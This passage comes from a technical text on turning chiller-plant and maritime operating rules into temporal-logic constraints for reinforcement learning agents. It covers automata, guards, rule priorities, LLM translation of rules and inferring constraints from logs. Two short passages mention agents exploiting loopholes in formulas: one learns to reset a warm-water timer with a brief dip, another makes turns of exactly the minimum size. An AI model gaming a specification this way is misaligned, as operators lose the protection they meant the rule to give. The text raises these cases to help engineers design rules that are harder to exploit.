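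Average robustness can be positive even when a plant breaks its rule most of the time. If the water is 0.1°F above the limit on nine afternoons and 5°F below it on the tenth, the mean robustness is +0.41. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues train their agent to maximise the probability of compliance and use average robustness only as an additional measure.

### What the agent has to remember

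Suppose chiller 2 must stay off for at least two hours after it stops. The agent is then allowed to restart it after five hours but not after 15 minutes. The temperatures, flows and on/off signals may be the same in both cases, so an agent that receives only current readings can't determine whether a start would comply.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Rules about time violate this assumption unless the designer adds information about the past to the state. One option is to add old readings, but the two-hour rule needs 24 past values of the chiller's on/off signal, and a rule that the chiller must run every two weeks needs 4,032. A timer that restarts at each switch replaces the 24 values with one number. In Darmstadt, the agent's state included the current run time of each heat and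 power unit. The mask could have enforced the minimum run time without it, but the agent would have had no information about how soon it could stop a unit.

When a rule involves several stages, the designer can use an automaton, a small set of states with conditions for moving between them. For a chiller that may switch at most once in two hours, it looks like this:

| State | Next state | Condition for moving |
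|---|---|---|
| Off, must stay off | Off, free to start | Timer reaches 120 minutes |
| Off, free to start | On, must stay on | Chiller starts; timer returns to 0 |
| On, must stay on | On, free to stop | Timer reaches 120 minutes |
| On, free to stop | Off, must stay off | Chiller stops; timer returns to 0 |

If the chiller switches while it must stay as it is, the automaton enters a fifth state, "rule broken". Software can turn formulas into automata, as Manganaris and colleagues do with a program library called SPOT. Rules that concern only order need no timer, because the automaton's state can record, for example, that the pump has started and the chiller may follow.

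In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) combine automata with timers and give the learner the plant's state, the automaton's state and the timer values. Once a timer passes the largest number in any rule, here 120 minutes, all higher values have the same effect, so the software can record them as "more than 120". With five-minute steps, each timer then has 26 possible values. Three chillers have 26³, or 17,576, combinations, which is a lot for a method that stores a separate estimate for every case, but a neural network needs only three more inputs.

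The timer should follow the chiller's measured status, not the agent's commands. In the trial, the agent and the existing controller alternated days, and the building management system could alter a command. If the existing controller stops a chiller at 23:50 and the agent's timer doesn't register the stop, the agent may restart the chiller at midnight and record full compliance.

### Learning methods from 2025 and 2026

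Roy and colleagues have the agent learn more from each experience by using other timer values as well as the actual one. If the agent starts a machine when the timer is at 130 minutes, the software also computes how the automaton would respond at nearby values, such as 115, so the agent can learn about a violation without committing one. Roy and colleagues also show that when time is continuous, there may be no best policy, because acting slightly sooner can always be slightly better. A plant that makes decisions every five minutes avoids that problem.

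Bozkurt and colleagues handle formulas in which one time rule contains another. Their method translates the formula into an automaton with a clock and keeps a list of open obligations, each with its own timer. The agent earns reward while the automaton is in acceptable states. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including several robot arms and a cart that balances a pole. The agent had to visit two regions in order and never leave a safe range. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit.

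Without the time limit, agents using the new method reached full compliance in four of the five tasks. The exception was a robot arm task in which ordinary methods were competitive. With the time limit, ordinary methods that received past readings or learned their own memory did much worse, while the new method almost always complied. One ordinary method received 500 past readings, which covered a whole episode, so it did not lack information. But the ordinary methods also learned from a different reward, based on robustness, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the reward. The list in these tests held up to 50 obligations, and the software discarded new ones when the list was full.

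Manganaris and colleagues split the formula into goals and safety conditions. For each possible action, a network predicts whether the smallest future safety margin will be positive, and the agent chooses only among actions predicted to keep it positive. The trial's agent filtered its actions in a similar way, but the new method also changes the safety condition as the task moves between stages. The team tested the method in simulations and on a real robot arm in a space like a storage cabinet.

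Plants often have years of logs but can run few experiments. Ansarifard and colleagues train transformer networks, the type used in language models, on recorded data and add a penalty when the generated sequences are likely to violate a formula. The penalty makes violations less likely but can't rule them out. They tested the method on a simulated navigation task.

*TGPO* (2025) adds the time, the progress through the task and the status of each constraint to the agent's state, while *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adds only the time step. Most methods aim for compliance at the end of training, but *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) proposes enforcing the formulas during training as well. This matters more at plants like those in the trial, where the agent learned on running equipment.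 None of these methods has been tested on a cooling or heating plant, so an engineer with a few simple rules may do better with timers and a mask.

### Guards and exceptions

A guard is the "if" part of a formula. The muggy-weather rule becomes G(clinic open and muggy ⇒ θ ≤ 45). The formula is also true whenever its guard is false, so if the dew point sensor sticks at 50°F, the rule never applies and the log shows perfect compliance. Counting how often each guard was true can help catch such failures.

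When a rule spans a period, the guard may change halfway through. Suppose that a chiller must run for two hours after each start while the clinic is open. It starts at 17:30, and the clinic closes at 18:00. The two formulas below give different answers:

$$G(\text{open and start}\Rightarrow G_{[0,120)}\,\text{on})\qquad\qquad G(\text{start}\Rightarrow G_{[0,120)}(\text{open}\Rightarrow\text{on}))$$

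In the left formula, the guard applies only at the start, so the chiller runs until 19:30, whereas in the right formula it applies throughout, so the chiller may stop at 18:00. The left formula is better if the rule is meant to protect the motor, since the closing time is then irrelevant, and the right one is better if the rule is meant to keep the clinic cool.

The plant's operating mode is another guard. The trial's agent always produced values both for running the compressors and for free cooling without them, and the plant used only those that applied to its current mode. A limit without a mode guard could therefore reject a good action because of a value the plant would not use.

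Adding a formula to a list of constraints can only forbid more behaviour. If the list limits the water to 45°F, a new line that permits 48°F after a request from the power grid has no effect, so someone has to edit the original rule's guard, the condition that determines when it applies. After ten exceptions, the guard is hard to read. In defeasible logic, a defeasible rule holds unless an exception defeats it, and each exception can be a separate rule with its own source and owner.

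Under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, when two ships under power meet on a collision course, usually one has to give way and the other has to keep its course and speed. *COLREGs-Informed RRT\* for Collision Avoidance of Marine Crafts* (2021) summarises the exception in Rule 17, which allows the ship that should hold its course to act to avoid a collision once the other is clearly not following the rules. An officer can judge when that is clear, but a program needs a test for it. Defeasible rules make a long list of exceptions easier to maintain, but every exception still has to depend on something the sensors can detect.

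### Which rule gives way

Rules can conflict even when the conditions for applying each one are correct. Suppose that chiller 2 stops at 12:05 and chiller 1 fails at 12:20. A two-hour minimum off time keeps chiller 2 off until 14:05, but keeping the clinic within its temperature limit requires starting chiller 2 at once. The operator has also said that the machine won't restart within half an hour of stopping, so it can't start before 12:35. A sensible priority order puts the half-hour wait first, the clinic's limit second and the two-hour rule last, so chiller 2 starts at 12:35. To encode this order, the engineer has to split "stay off" into a short rule that protects the motor and a longer one that limits wear, and give them different priorities.

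Adding an exception for a failed chiller to the two-hour rule would lead to the same restart as ranking the rules, but there would be no violation to count because the rule wouldn't apply. Under a ranking, the restart breaks the two-hour rule, and the log should show it.

The Darmstadt plant's design ranks the storage tank's temperature limits above the mask. The mask keeps a unit running for three hours, but the existing controller takes over if the tank's temperature goes outside those limits.

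*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) ranks the international collision regulations (COLREGs) for an agent that steers a ship. An emergency rule that calls for a last-minute manoeuvre ranks first. The three rules for giving way (when ships cross, meet head-on or overtake) rank second together, and the rule to hold course ranks last. The program follows the ordinary rules until a collision becomes likely, then switches to an emergency controller. At each step, the agent can choose only actions that the program has verified.

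In simulation, the agent never collided and never broke the formal rules, while agents that were only penalised for violations did both. The result depends on strong assumptions, including perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. The simulation also includes only one other ship, because with three ships in total, one may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for the other, and the COLREGs don't specify what to do then. A programmer could decide which rule takes priority, but that choice would have no basis in law. At a plant, the person responsible for both rules should make the choice before the agent runs.

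### Defining a vague term

Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires ships to act "in ample time" and with due regard to good seamanship. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging compliance because they were written in the 1970s for human sailors. Road traffic rules have similar problems. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) cites Maierhofer and colleagues, who put motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020 and intersection rules in 2022.

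*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) shows how a formula can replace "ample time". It adapts Krasowski and Althoff's rules for giving way, and in simplified form it reads:

$$G\big(\text{persistent encounter}\Rightarrow F_{W_1}\,\text{manoeuvre}\ \wedge\ F_{W_2}\,\text{off collision course}\big)$$

The formal rule replaces "ample time" with two time windows. If an encounter persists, the ship must manoeuvre at some point in W₁ and be off its collision course at some point in W₂, which is twice as long. Anyone can then check a ship's track against these windows. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses formal rules of this kind to monitor a ship in real time, allowing for uncertainty about where the other vessel may go.

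The formula leaves out much of what a good officer would consider. A turn in the last second of the window counts as much as one in the first. "Eventually" requires a condition to hold at only one moment, so a ship that turns away and then back can satisfy both parts. An officer would act earlier in fog or when the other ship is slow to respond, but the windows have the same length in all conditions unless someone adds guards. The COLREGs also call for manoeuvres large enough for other ships to notice, which takes fuel and time. If a programmer defines "large enough" as a turn of 20 degrees, an agent minimizing fuel use will turn exactly 20 degrees, even when the other crew can barely see it.

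The two-hour chiller rule has the same weakness because it is also a definition of "too frequently". It forbids a restart after 119 minutes, even on the hottest day of the year. If it means a start-to-start interval, it also permits 12 starts a day for months, which many operators would call too frequent. Adding a second rule, such as at most four starts a day, would come closer to what they mean. The rule's entry in the register should keep the operator's words beside the formula, so that when the agent does something permitted but odd, someone can check whether the wording or the formula is wrong.

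## Drafting formulas with language models and checking them with practitioners

Few plants employ anyone who writes temporal logic, and a register can hold dozens of rules that have to be written in it. A language model can draft a formula from an English sentence in seconds. Someone then has to check that the draft matches what the operator meant, and in experiments people have done this badly when they had to read the formula itself.

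### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the register contains the sentence "After chiller 2 stops, keep it off for at least half an hour." Many recent systems begin by finding the atomic statements, the parts that are either true or false at any moment. Here they are "chiller 2 stops" and "it is off", and the system has to identify "it" as the chiller. Replacing these statements with p and q gives "After p, keep q for at least half an hour." Sentences about ships or robots can have the same form, so a model that has learned the pattern in one field may be able to handle it in another.

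The model then translates the structure into temporal logic, which gives G(p ⇒ G<sub>[0,30)</sub> q) with times in minutes.

Finally, someone has to match p and q to signals. "Off" could mean that the controller has sent a stop command, that the chiller's status signal has changed, or that the motor draws no current. If the compressor takes two minutes to run down, a timer that starts at the command ends two minutes too early. A language model can suggest a signal from a list of sensor names, but the names are rarely enough to determine which signal is correct.

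Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on hand-written definitions of this kind. Their method instead trains a classifier on recordings that people have labelled with the statements true at each step. They tested it on a simple grid world and a simulated robot. Hand-written definitions are good enough for "on", "off" and "open", but a classifier might help with "chiller 2 is humming" if the plant has a microphone and an operator willing to label the recordings.

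### Allowing only valid formulas

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system that restricts the model's output at both language stages. Some earlier systems had a general model rewrite the sentence with placeholders, and it sometimes changed other words too. In one example, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which alters the formula. GraFT instead uses a smaller model, BERT, to give each word a number, which is 0 if the word belongs to no atomic statement and otherwise identifies the statement. Because BERT only labels the words, it can't drop or reword any.

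Another model, T5, then writes the formula one symbol at a time. Ordinarily it would choose each symbol from a vocabulary of 32,182, but GraFT tracks the grammar of temporal logic and blocks every symbol that cannot come next, which leaves between 1 and 20. GraFT does the same during training, so T5 does not have to learn to avoid the blocked symbols. The resulting formula is always grammatical but may still be wrong. All four readings of the two-hour chiller rule, for example, are grammatical.

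English and colleagues tested GraFT on 1,000 examples from each of three collections of robot commands, CW, GLTL and Navi. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for GraFT and two earlier systems.

| System | Training | CW | GLTL | Navi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Spec, using GPT-4o-mini | None | 78.6 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| NL2TL, using GPT-4 and T5 | 2,000 examples | 96.7 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
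| GraFT | 500 examples | 97.7 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| GraFT | 2,000 examples | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| NL2TL | Only the other two collections | 60.2 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| GraFT | Only the other two collections | 63.2 | 41.1 | 21.2 |

The scores above 99% are less impressive than they look because the collections contain few different formulas. CW has 2,130 sentences but only 39 different formulas, while GLTL has 188 formulas and Navi has 142. A set of 2,000 training examples probably includes most of the formulas in the test, so the model mainly has to pick the right one. A plant's rules would be new to the model, so the last row is a better guide to how it would do there. The drop in that row is still hard to interpret. Unfamiliar sentences can't explain all of it, because in the same experiment GraFT scored only 48 to 73% on the collections it had trained on.

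Long rules are harder for general models. On CW sentences, GPT-4 identified the atomic statements correctly 96% of the time in the ordinary test but only 70% of the time when a sentence contained 11 to 15 of them. BERT's accuracy fell only from 99% to 96%. An engineer using a general model should probably split a long rule into several short ones first.

### Times, units and thresholds

Most plant rules need time windows and sensor values, which the formulas in these tests lack. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) translate sentences into signal temporal logic, which can express both. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which a company can run on its own computers without sending its rules to an outside service.

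In ReasonSTL, the model calls ordinary programs to do the arithmetic. For example, one converts "30 minutes" to 1,800 seconds, and another converts 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The model then builds the formula from these results. During training, it was rewarded for a correct formula and for each correct step before the first mistake. The steps received less reward if the formula was wrong, so plausible reasoning that led to the wrong rule received little.

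Ye and colleagues also distinguish a state from an event, a difference that is often unclear in everyday English. For example, in the rule "When the water rises above 45°F, start another chiller within ten minutes," "rises above" could mean the moment of crossing, in which case one start is enough. If it instead means every reading above 45°F, the formula requires a new start within ten minutes of each one, so the plant would have to keep starting chillers until the water cooled. Ambiguous events of this kind were among ReasonSTL's main sources of error.

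For testing, Ye and colleagues built STL-Bench, which has 28,880 English and Chinese sentences paired with formulas and covers 33 engineering settings, such as boilers and batteries. About 73% of the sentences require a calculation. The team also had people write roughly 200 requirements without the templates used to produce the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for ReasonSTL and two general models.

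| Model | English sentences, scored by software | English sentences, scored by people | Hand-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31 | 50 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 53 | 53 |

The software compared each formula with a single reference formula and required the same structure, signal names and numbers, apart from a small numerical tolerance. When people instead judged 100 random cases by whether the formula kept the sentence's meaning, ReasonSTL's 25-point lead over Claude disappeared, so much of that lead probably came from matching the reference's form. On the hand-written requirements, the difference between 54% and 53% is about two sentences. ReasonSTL is therefore about as accurate as a much larger general model, which matters to a plant that wants to keep its rules private. But all three got nearly half of the formulas wrong.

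Scores also depend heavily on the test. On DeepSTL, an older set of sentences generated from a fixed grammar, a version of ReasonSTL without the calculation programs reached 81%, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 66%, and the untrained Qwen3-4B reached 11%. Newer general models may do better on all of these tests, but a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without seeing the test sentences.

### When the sentence is incomplete

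A language model wrote most of the sentences in STL-Bench from formulas that were already fixed, so each of those sentences contained everything its formula needed. An operator's sentence, like the one about muggy weather, often lacks the threshold, the time window and a usable guard. Several formulas could fit it, and there is no reference formula until someone asks the operator what she meant.

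When an operator's rule leaves out a temperature, a language model will usually produce a formula anyway. It may well write 45°F, because that is a common temperature for chilled water. The engineer may then assume the operator specified it. Restricting the output to valid formulas doesn't help, since a valid formula needs a number there. It is safer to complete the rule record before translating, or to have the model list the missing fields instead of filling them in. Ye and colleagues describe some earlier systems that ask the user to clarify ambiguous commands, which also leaves the decision with a person.

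In manuals and operating procedures, a threshold may be in a table ten pages from the sentence that depends on it, and rules are often mixed with advice and explanation. The hand-written requirements in STL-Bench are closer to real text than the template sentences are. But they were written for a translation test, so a score of 54% on them is a poor guide to how a model would handle a chiller manual.

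Translation also can't supply a rule that no operator or document has stated, such as a requirement that the pump keep running after the compressor stops. A language model might suggest this rule if an engineer asked what was missing, since the practice is common. The engineer should enter the suggestion in the register as a candidate, and someone who knows the plant should confirm it.

### How people misread temporal logic

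Language models make enough errors that *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls for accurate human supervision of their translations. Accurate supervisors may be hard to find. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the talk's short introduction to linear temporal logic.

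Four rounds of surveys tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. An initial round with 90 students supplied likely errors and questions for the later rounds, in which most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. The students got about 23% of the answers wrong when they translated formulas into English, and 47% when they translated English into formulas. The 29 researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. Writing formulas was therefore harder than reading them, and engineers have to write them to turn rules into constraints.

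The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". At a plant, "compressor on ⇒ pump on" without "always" applies only at the first moment of the log, so the pump could stop a minute later without breaking the rule. In a subtler error, an engineer who wants to say that chiller 2 starts exactly once might write "eventually, chiller 2 starts and never starts again". A log with five starts satisfies this formula, because the chiller never starts again after the fifth. Four of the researchers' answers had this type of error.

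Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested a task closer to approving a rule. They showed 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person received 30 sets of constraints in signal temporal logic and judged whether each set was valid (every plan that met it would win), whether some plan could meet it and still lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

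On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid constraints and usually wrong about the dangerous ones, which allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

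Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly, and the people who had it were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also presented some constraints as indented English text and others as decision trees. People preferred the text but were not significantly more accurate with it. A facility manager therefore needs more than an English paraphrase of a formula before approving it.

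*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study in which 55 people had only to judge whether constraints were valid or invalid. Some participants had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For part of this group, software also checked that the paths met the constraints. Average accuracy was 67% for those who received the software's feedback, 66% for those who drew without it and 62% for those who drew nothing, and the differences were not significant. The comparison seems to have included only 45 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a person who misunderstands a formula can easily draw three winning paths without thinking of a losing one.

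Training may help the engineers who write formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, provide a catalogue of errors and tests for several groups of users. A plant could give these to whoever drafts its rules. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, present a browser game in which a wizard can cast a spell only when a temporal formula is true. They intend it as an introduction to the logic, and its cards do not yet include "until", an operator that many of the students misread. Neither resource would teach a busy facility manager enough to approve 83 limits.

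### Reading a rule back with example traces

Practitioners don't need to read formulas if software can show them what the formulas allow. Siu and colleagues recommend research on showing example behaviour beside each formula. A trace is a record of readings and events over time, such as an afternoon's water temperatures. Greenman and colleagues think that asking for one trace that satisfies a formula and one that violates it might have prevented some of the errors they saw. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool of this kind, STL Debugger, and reports that generating examples from draft formulas was useful even to the paper's authors, who knew logic well.

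Judging one trace is also easier than thinking through every behaviour that a formula permits. When 57 students in the survey by Greenman and colleagues judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, the errors that the researchers classified made up about one in eight answers. Those students still had to read the formula, but in the procedure below the practitioner only has to decide whether the plant behaved acceptably.

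1. For each number in the rule, generate one trace that just satisfies the formula and one that just breaks it. Keep the other quantities well inside their limits, so that a verdict concerns only that number.
2. Draw each trace as a chart with clock times and the plant's usual units. Mix the traces, add one or two obvious violations, and hide the formula's results.
3. Ask the practitioner, "Would you have stepped in, and when?" Record the answer and the reason before showing the formula's result.
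4. Compare the two. The rule is too loose if only the formula allows the trace, and too tight if only the practitioner accepts it.
5. Change the formula, then run it again on every trace that the practitioner has already judged.

"Just" should mean a difference that matters to an operator, such as one degree or five minutes, because nobody can say whether 45.1°F is acceptable when 44.9°F is. The obvious violations are there to catch practitioners who approve everything, since someone who accepts water at 60°F is probably not looking at the charts.

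A practitioner who judges two traces for each of 83 limits would give 166 verdicts, which takes just under three hours at a minute each. Simple limits on a single command hardly need this check, so the practitioner can spend most of that time on rules with guards and time windows.

### A window that starts too early

The power grid sometimes asks an invented plant to reduce its electricity use. Its operator says, "When the grid asks, I let the water go up to 48 for an hour." The usual limit is 45°F. A language model drafts this exception, with times in minutes:

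$$G(\theta>45\Rightarrow O_{[0,60]}\,\text{request})$$

Here θ is the water temperature, and O<sub>[0,60]</sub> means "at some moment in the last 60 minutes". In English, the formula means that the water may be above 45°F only within an hour after a request. This sounds like what the operator said, and she would probably approve it. A separate rule keeps the water at or below 48°F.

The engineer uses software to generate traces 1 and 2 for a muggy afternoon, with a request at 14:00 and a reading every five minutes. After both are accepted, the engineer extends the warm period to find the longest one the operator will accept.

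| Trace | First reading above 45°F | Last reading above 45°F | Draft formula | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:20 | 15:00 | Allows | Accepts |
| 2 | 14:20 | 15:05 | Forbids | Accepts |
| 3 | 14:20 | 15:20 | Forbids | Accepts |
| 4 | 14:20 | 15:25 | Forbids | Rejects |

Trace 2 shows that the window is wrong, but two corrections would fit all four verdicts. The exception could end 80 minutes after the request or an hour after the water first gets warm. The engineer needs a trace that one correction allows and the other forbids. In trace 5, the water is above 45°F from 14:05 to 15:15. The 80-minute version allows this because the last warm reading comes 75 minutes after the request, but the one-hour version forbids it because the water has been warm for 70 minutes. The operator rejects the trace, which means she counts the hour from when the water gets warm.

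The corrected rule also has to keep its connection to the request, or the water could be warm for an hour at any time. Let w be the minutes since the first warm reading and r the minutes from the request to that reading:

$$G(\theta>45\Rightarrow w\le 60\ \wedge\ r\le L)$$

L, the longest acceptable delay, is still unknown. The operator accepted a delay of 20 minutes in trace 3. If she rejects a delay of two hours, five more verdicts are enough to find L to the nearest five minutes by halving the range, as in the interviews.

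The new formula also needs to be checked with the operator using example traces. Suppose L is 60. The water could be warm from 14:05 to 14:50, drop to 45°F for one reading at 14:55, and be warm again from 15:00 to 16:00. The dip resets w, so the formula allows nearly two hours of warm water after one request. An agent that saves energy by warming the water could learn to exploit this gap. Asking the operator whether such a trace is acceptable would show whether the rule should limit the total warm time instead.

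The original draft ended the exception too early, which was an error on the side of caution. Nobody would have complained about the clinic's air, but the chillers would have worked harder while the grid was still short of power, and the operator might have concluded that the agent ignored such requests.

### What the traces still miss

The Siu and Hurley experiments support parts of this procedure but did not test it. Agreement on a few traces does not prove that a formula is right. The traces vary only the quantities that appear in the formula, so if the limit should also depend on whether a restaurant is full and the formula has no term for that, no generated trace will include the restaurant. Starting from a real day's log and changing only the relevant readings gives the practitioner more detail to react to and makes a missing condition easier to notice.

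Generated readings can also be physically impossible. Software that only has to satisfy a formula may produce a trace in which the water warms from 42 to 48°F in five minutes. An operator might reject that trace because it looks like a broken thermometer, and the engineer would wrongly tighten the limit. Engineers can reduce this risk by using edited logs or a simulator, and they can usually catch the mistake from the reason the operator gives.

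Any error in how a formula is connected to the sensors also affects the charts that operators use to check it. If the thermometer reads low, the formula and the operator will both accept water that is too warm.

A single afternoon also doesn't show how often something happens. An operator may accept an hour of warm water after a grid request because she pictures two requests a summer. If requests come every weekday in August, she may want a different limit. If an agent could use an exception repeatedly, the engineer should show her a month in which it does.

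## Inferring unstated rules from operating data and interventions

Engineers can look for unstated rules in records of what operators do. An operator might not be able to say how often a cooling tower fan may start, but the plant's computer has usually recorded every start. The log contains only what happened, so the engineer has to infer prohibitions from the actions that are missing.

### From a missing action to a constraint

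Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning looks for a good policy, given a reward and a set of constraints. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* instead looks for the constraints, given a reward and an expert's recorded behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges, in which the expert takes the longer route because a lion is sitting on the shorter one. Someone who sees only the detour can still conclude that there is a reason to avoid the short bridge.

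At a chiller plant, the method would work like this:

1. Assume a reward, such as the negative of energy use, and assume that the operators were trying to maximise it.
2. Use a simulator or a learned model to find commands that would have earned more than the operators' own.
3. Note which of these commands the operators never gave.
4. Propose a constraint that forbids many of the missing commands and none of the recorded ones.
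5. Optimise again under that constraint, and repeat until the optimised behaviour resembles the operators'.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a problem of probability. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and let C be a proposed set of constraints. Then

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\begin{cases}e^{\beta R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if }\xi\text{ obeys }C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

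R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. β measures how reliably the expert chooses the best option, and at β = 0 the expert chooses at random. Z(C) is the sum of e<sup>βR</sup> over every trajectory that obeys C, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rewards of the recorded trajectories are fixed, so a constraint can make the record more likely only by reducing Z(C). The best constraint therefore allows every recorded trajectory and rules out as much as possible of what the expert would otherwise probably have done.

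Without further restrictions, the constraints that best explain the record are those that forbid everything not in it. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the explanation. In a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, the procedure found several of the real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. Hardly any sensible route would use that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was weak evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the constraints it found were false. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it located the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

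The method can also find only constraints that every demonstration obeys. If a sensor fault once sent the chilled water setpoint to 41°F for a night, the method would miss a 42°F minimum. The engineer has to remove such nights from the data beforehand, which requires some idea of what the rule is.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm goes through a finite list of states, which is impossible for a plant with 50 continuous readings. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network ζ instead, which gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores, and then the scores change in the direction

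$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j)$$

where the τ<sub>i</sub> are the expert's N trajectories and the τ̂<sub>j</sub> are M of the agent's. The left term raises the scores where the expert goes, and the right term lowers them where the agent goes. When both go to the same places, the terms cancel. A further term favours scores near 1, so that the network forbids as little as it can.

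Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to go back beyond a certain line. The agents learned to respect the line, as did agents trained with a variant of a well-known imitation method. The team then transferred the learned constraints to a different robot and to a damaged one. The new method's constraints still worked, but those from the imitation method and from a simple classifier forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. Neither robot broke the real constraint, so counting violations would not have revealed this problem.

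The network scores each step from that step alone. To learn a two-hour minimum off time for a chiller, it would need a timer among its inputs, and the engineer would have to suspect such a rule before adding the timer. The method also needs a simulator for the agent to practise in. Anwar and colleagues mention plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build, and suggest learning from logs alone as future work.

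### Methods that need no violations

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from records of an expert operating the system. The method first learns from these records how the system responds to commands. It then randomly changes the commands in short stretches of the record and predicts the results. If the predicted reward for a changed stretch is higher than the expert's, the method treats that stretch as a probable constraint violation.

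This inference is provably valid under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert is optimal, but another sequence of commands from the same starting point, followed by the best permitted continuation, would have earned more. That sequence must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert could have used it and would not have been optimal.

The results are good by the standards of the field. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted forbidden area with the real one by dividing their overlap by their combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed data. However, for every method, the test marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden, so it measured how well the method predicted the area's location more than its size. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained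 with the new constraints had 34.6 to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE, but still had some. Each task used 50,000 steps of expert data, equivalent to nearly six months of plant records taken every five minutes.

Finding the exact value of a limit is harder. In a separate test, the form of the constraint was known, and the only missing number was the position that a robot must not go behind. The correct value was −3 for both robots.

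| Robot | Zhang and colleagues' estimate | ICSDICE's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −2.05 | −3.99 |

For BlockedAnt, one method's estimate is about one unit too strict and the other's is about one unit too lenient. An engineer who ran only one method would have no reason to doubt its estimate, so it is worth running two and asking the operator about any disagreement.

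### A log with no setpoint below 42°F

Suppose a year of plant records contains no chilled water setpoint below 42°F. Colder water may be forbidden, perhaps because a chiller trips. It may instead be unprofitable, or nobody may have tried it.

The table shows how the assumed reward affects the choice between the first two explanations. For each setpoint, it gives the hourly energy use under two invented assumptions about the plant, and the probability that an operator with no rule would choose that setpoint. At the β used here, every extra 4 kWh makes an option about 2.7 times less likely.

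| Setpoint | Energy if colder water saves power | Probability | Energy if colder water costs power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40°F | 500 kWh | 64% | 516 kWh | 1% |
| 41°F | 504 kWh | 23% | 512 kWh | 3% |
| 42°F | 508 kWh | 9% | 508 kWh | 9% |
| 43°F | 512 kWh | 3% | 504 kWh | 23% |
| 44°F | 516 kWh | 1% | 500 kWh | 64% |

If operators make ten independent choices of chilled water temperature and none is below 42°F, the strength of the evidence for a rule depends on what the engineer assumes about energy. If colder water reduces power use, the chance of seeing these choices without a rule is about one in 750 million, so something must have stopped the operators from going lower. If colder water increases power use, the chance is 64%, and the log is almost no evidence of a rule. In the small simulated plant described at the start, the most efficient chilled water temperature at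 heavy load was about 5.6°C (42°F), so operators of such a plant would rarely go lower even if they were free to.

Further data can help separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | A lower limit in the manual or a work order; operators who raise the setpoint whenever it falls to 41°F, even when that costs energy |
| Unprofitable | Measurements or a reliable model showing that 41°F uses more energy at every load in the log |
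| Never tried | A control program that cannot produce a value below 42°F, and no record of anyone setting one by hand |

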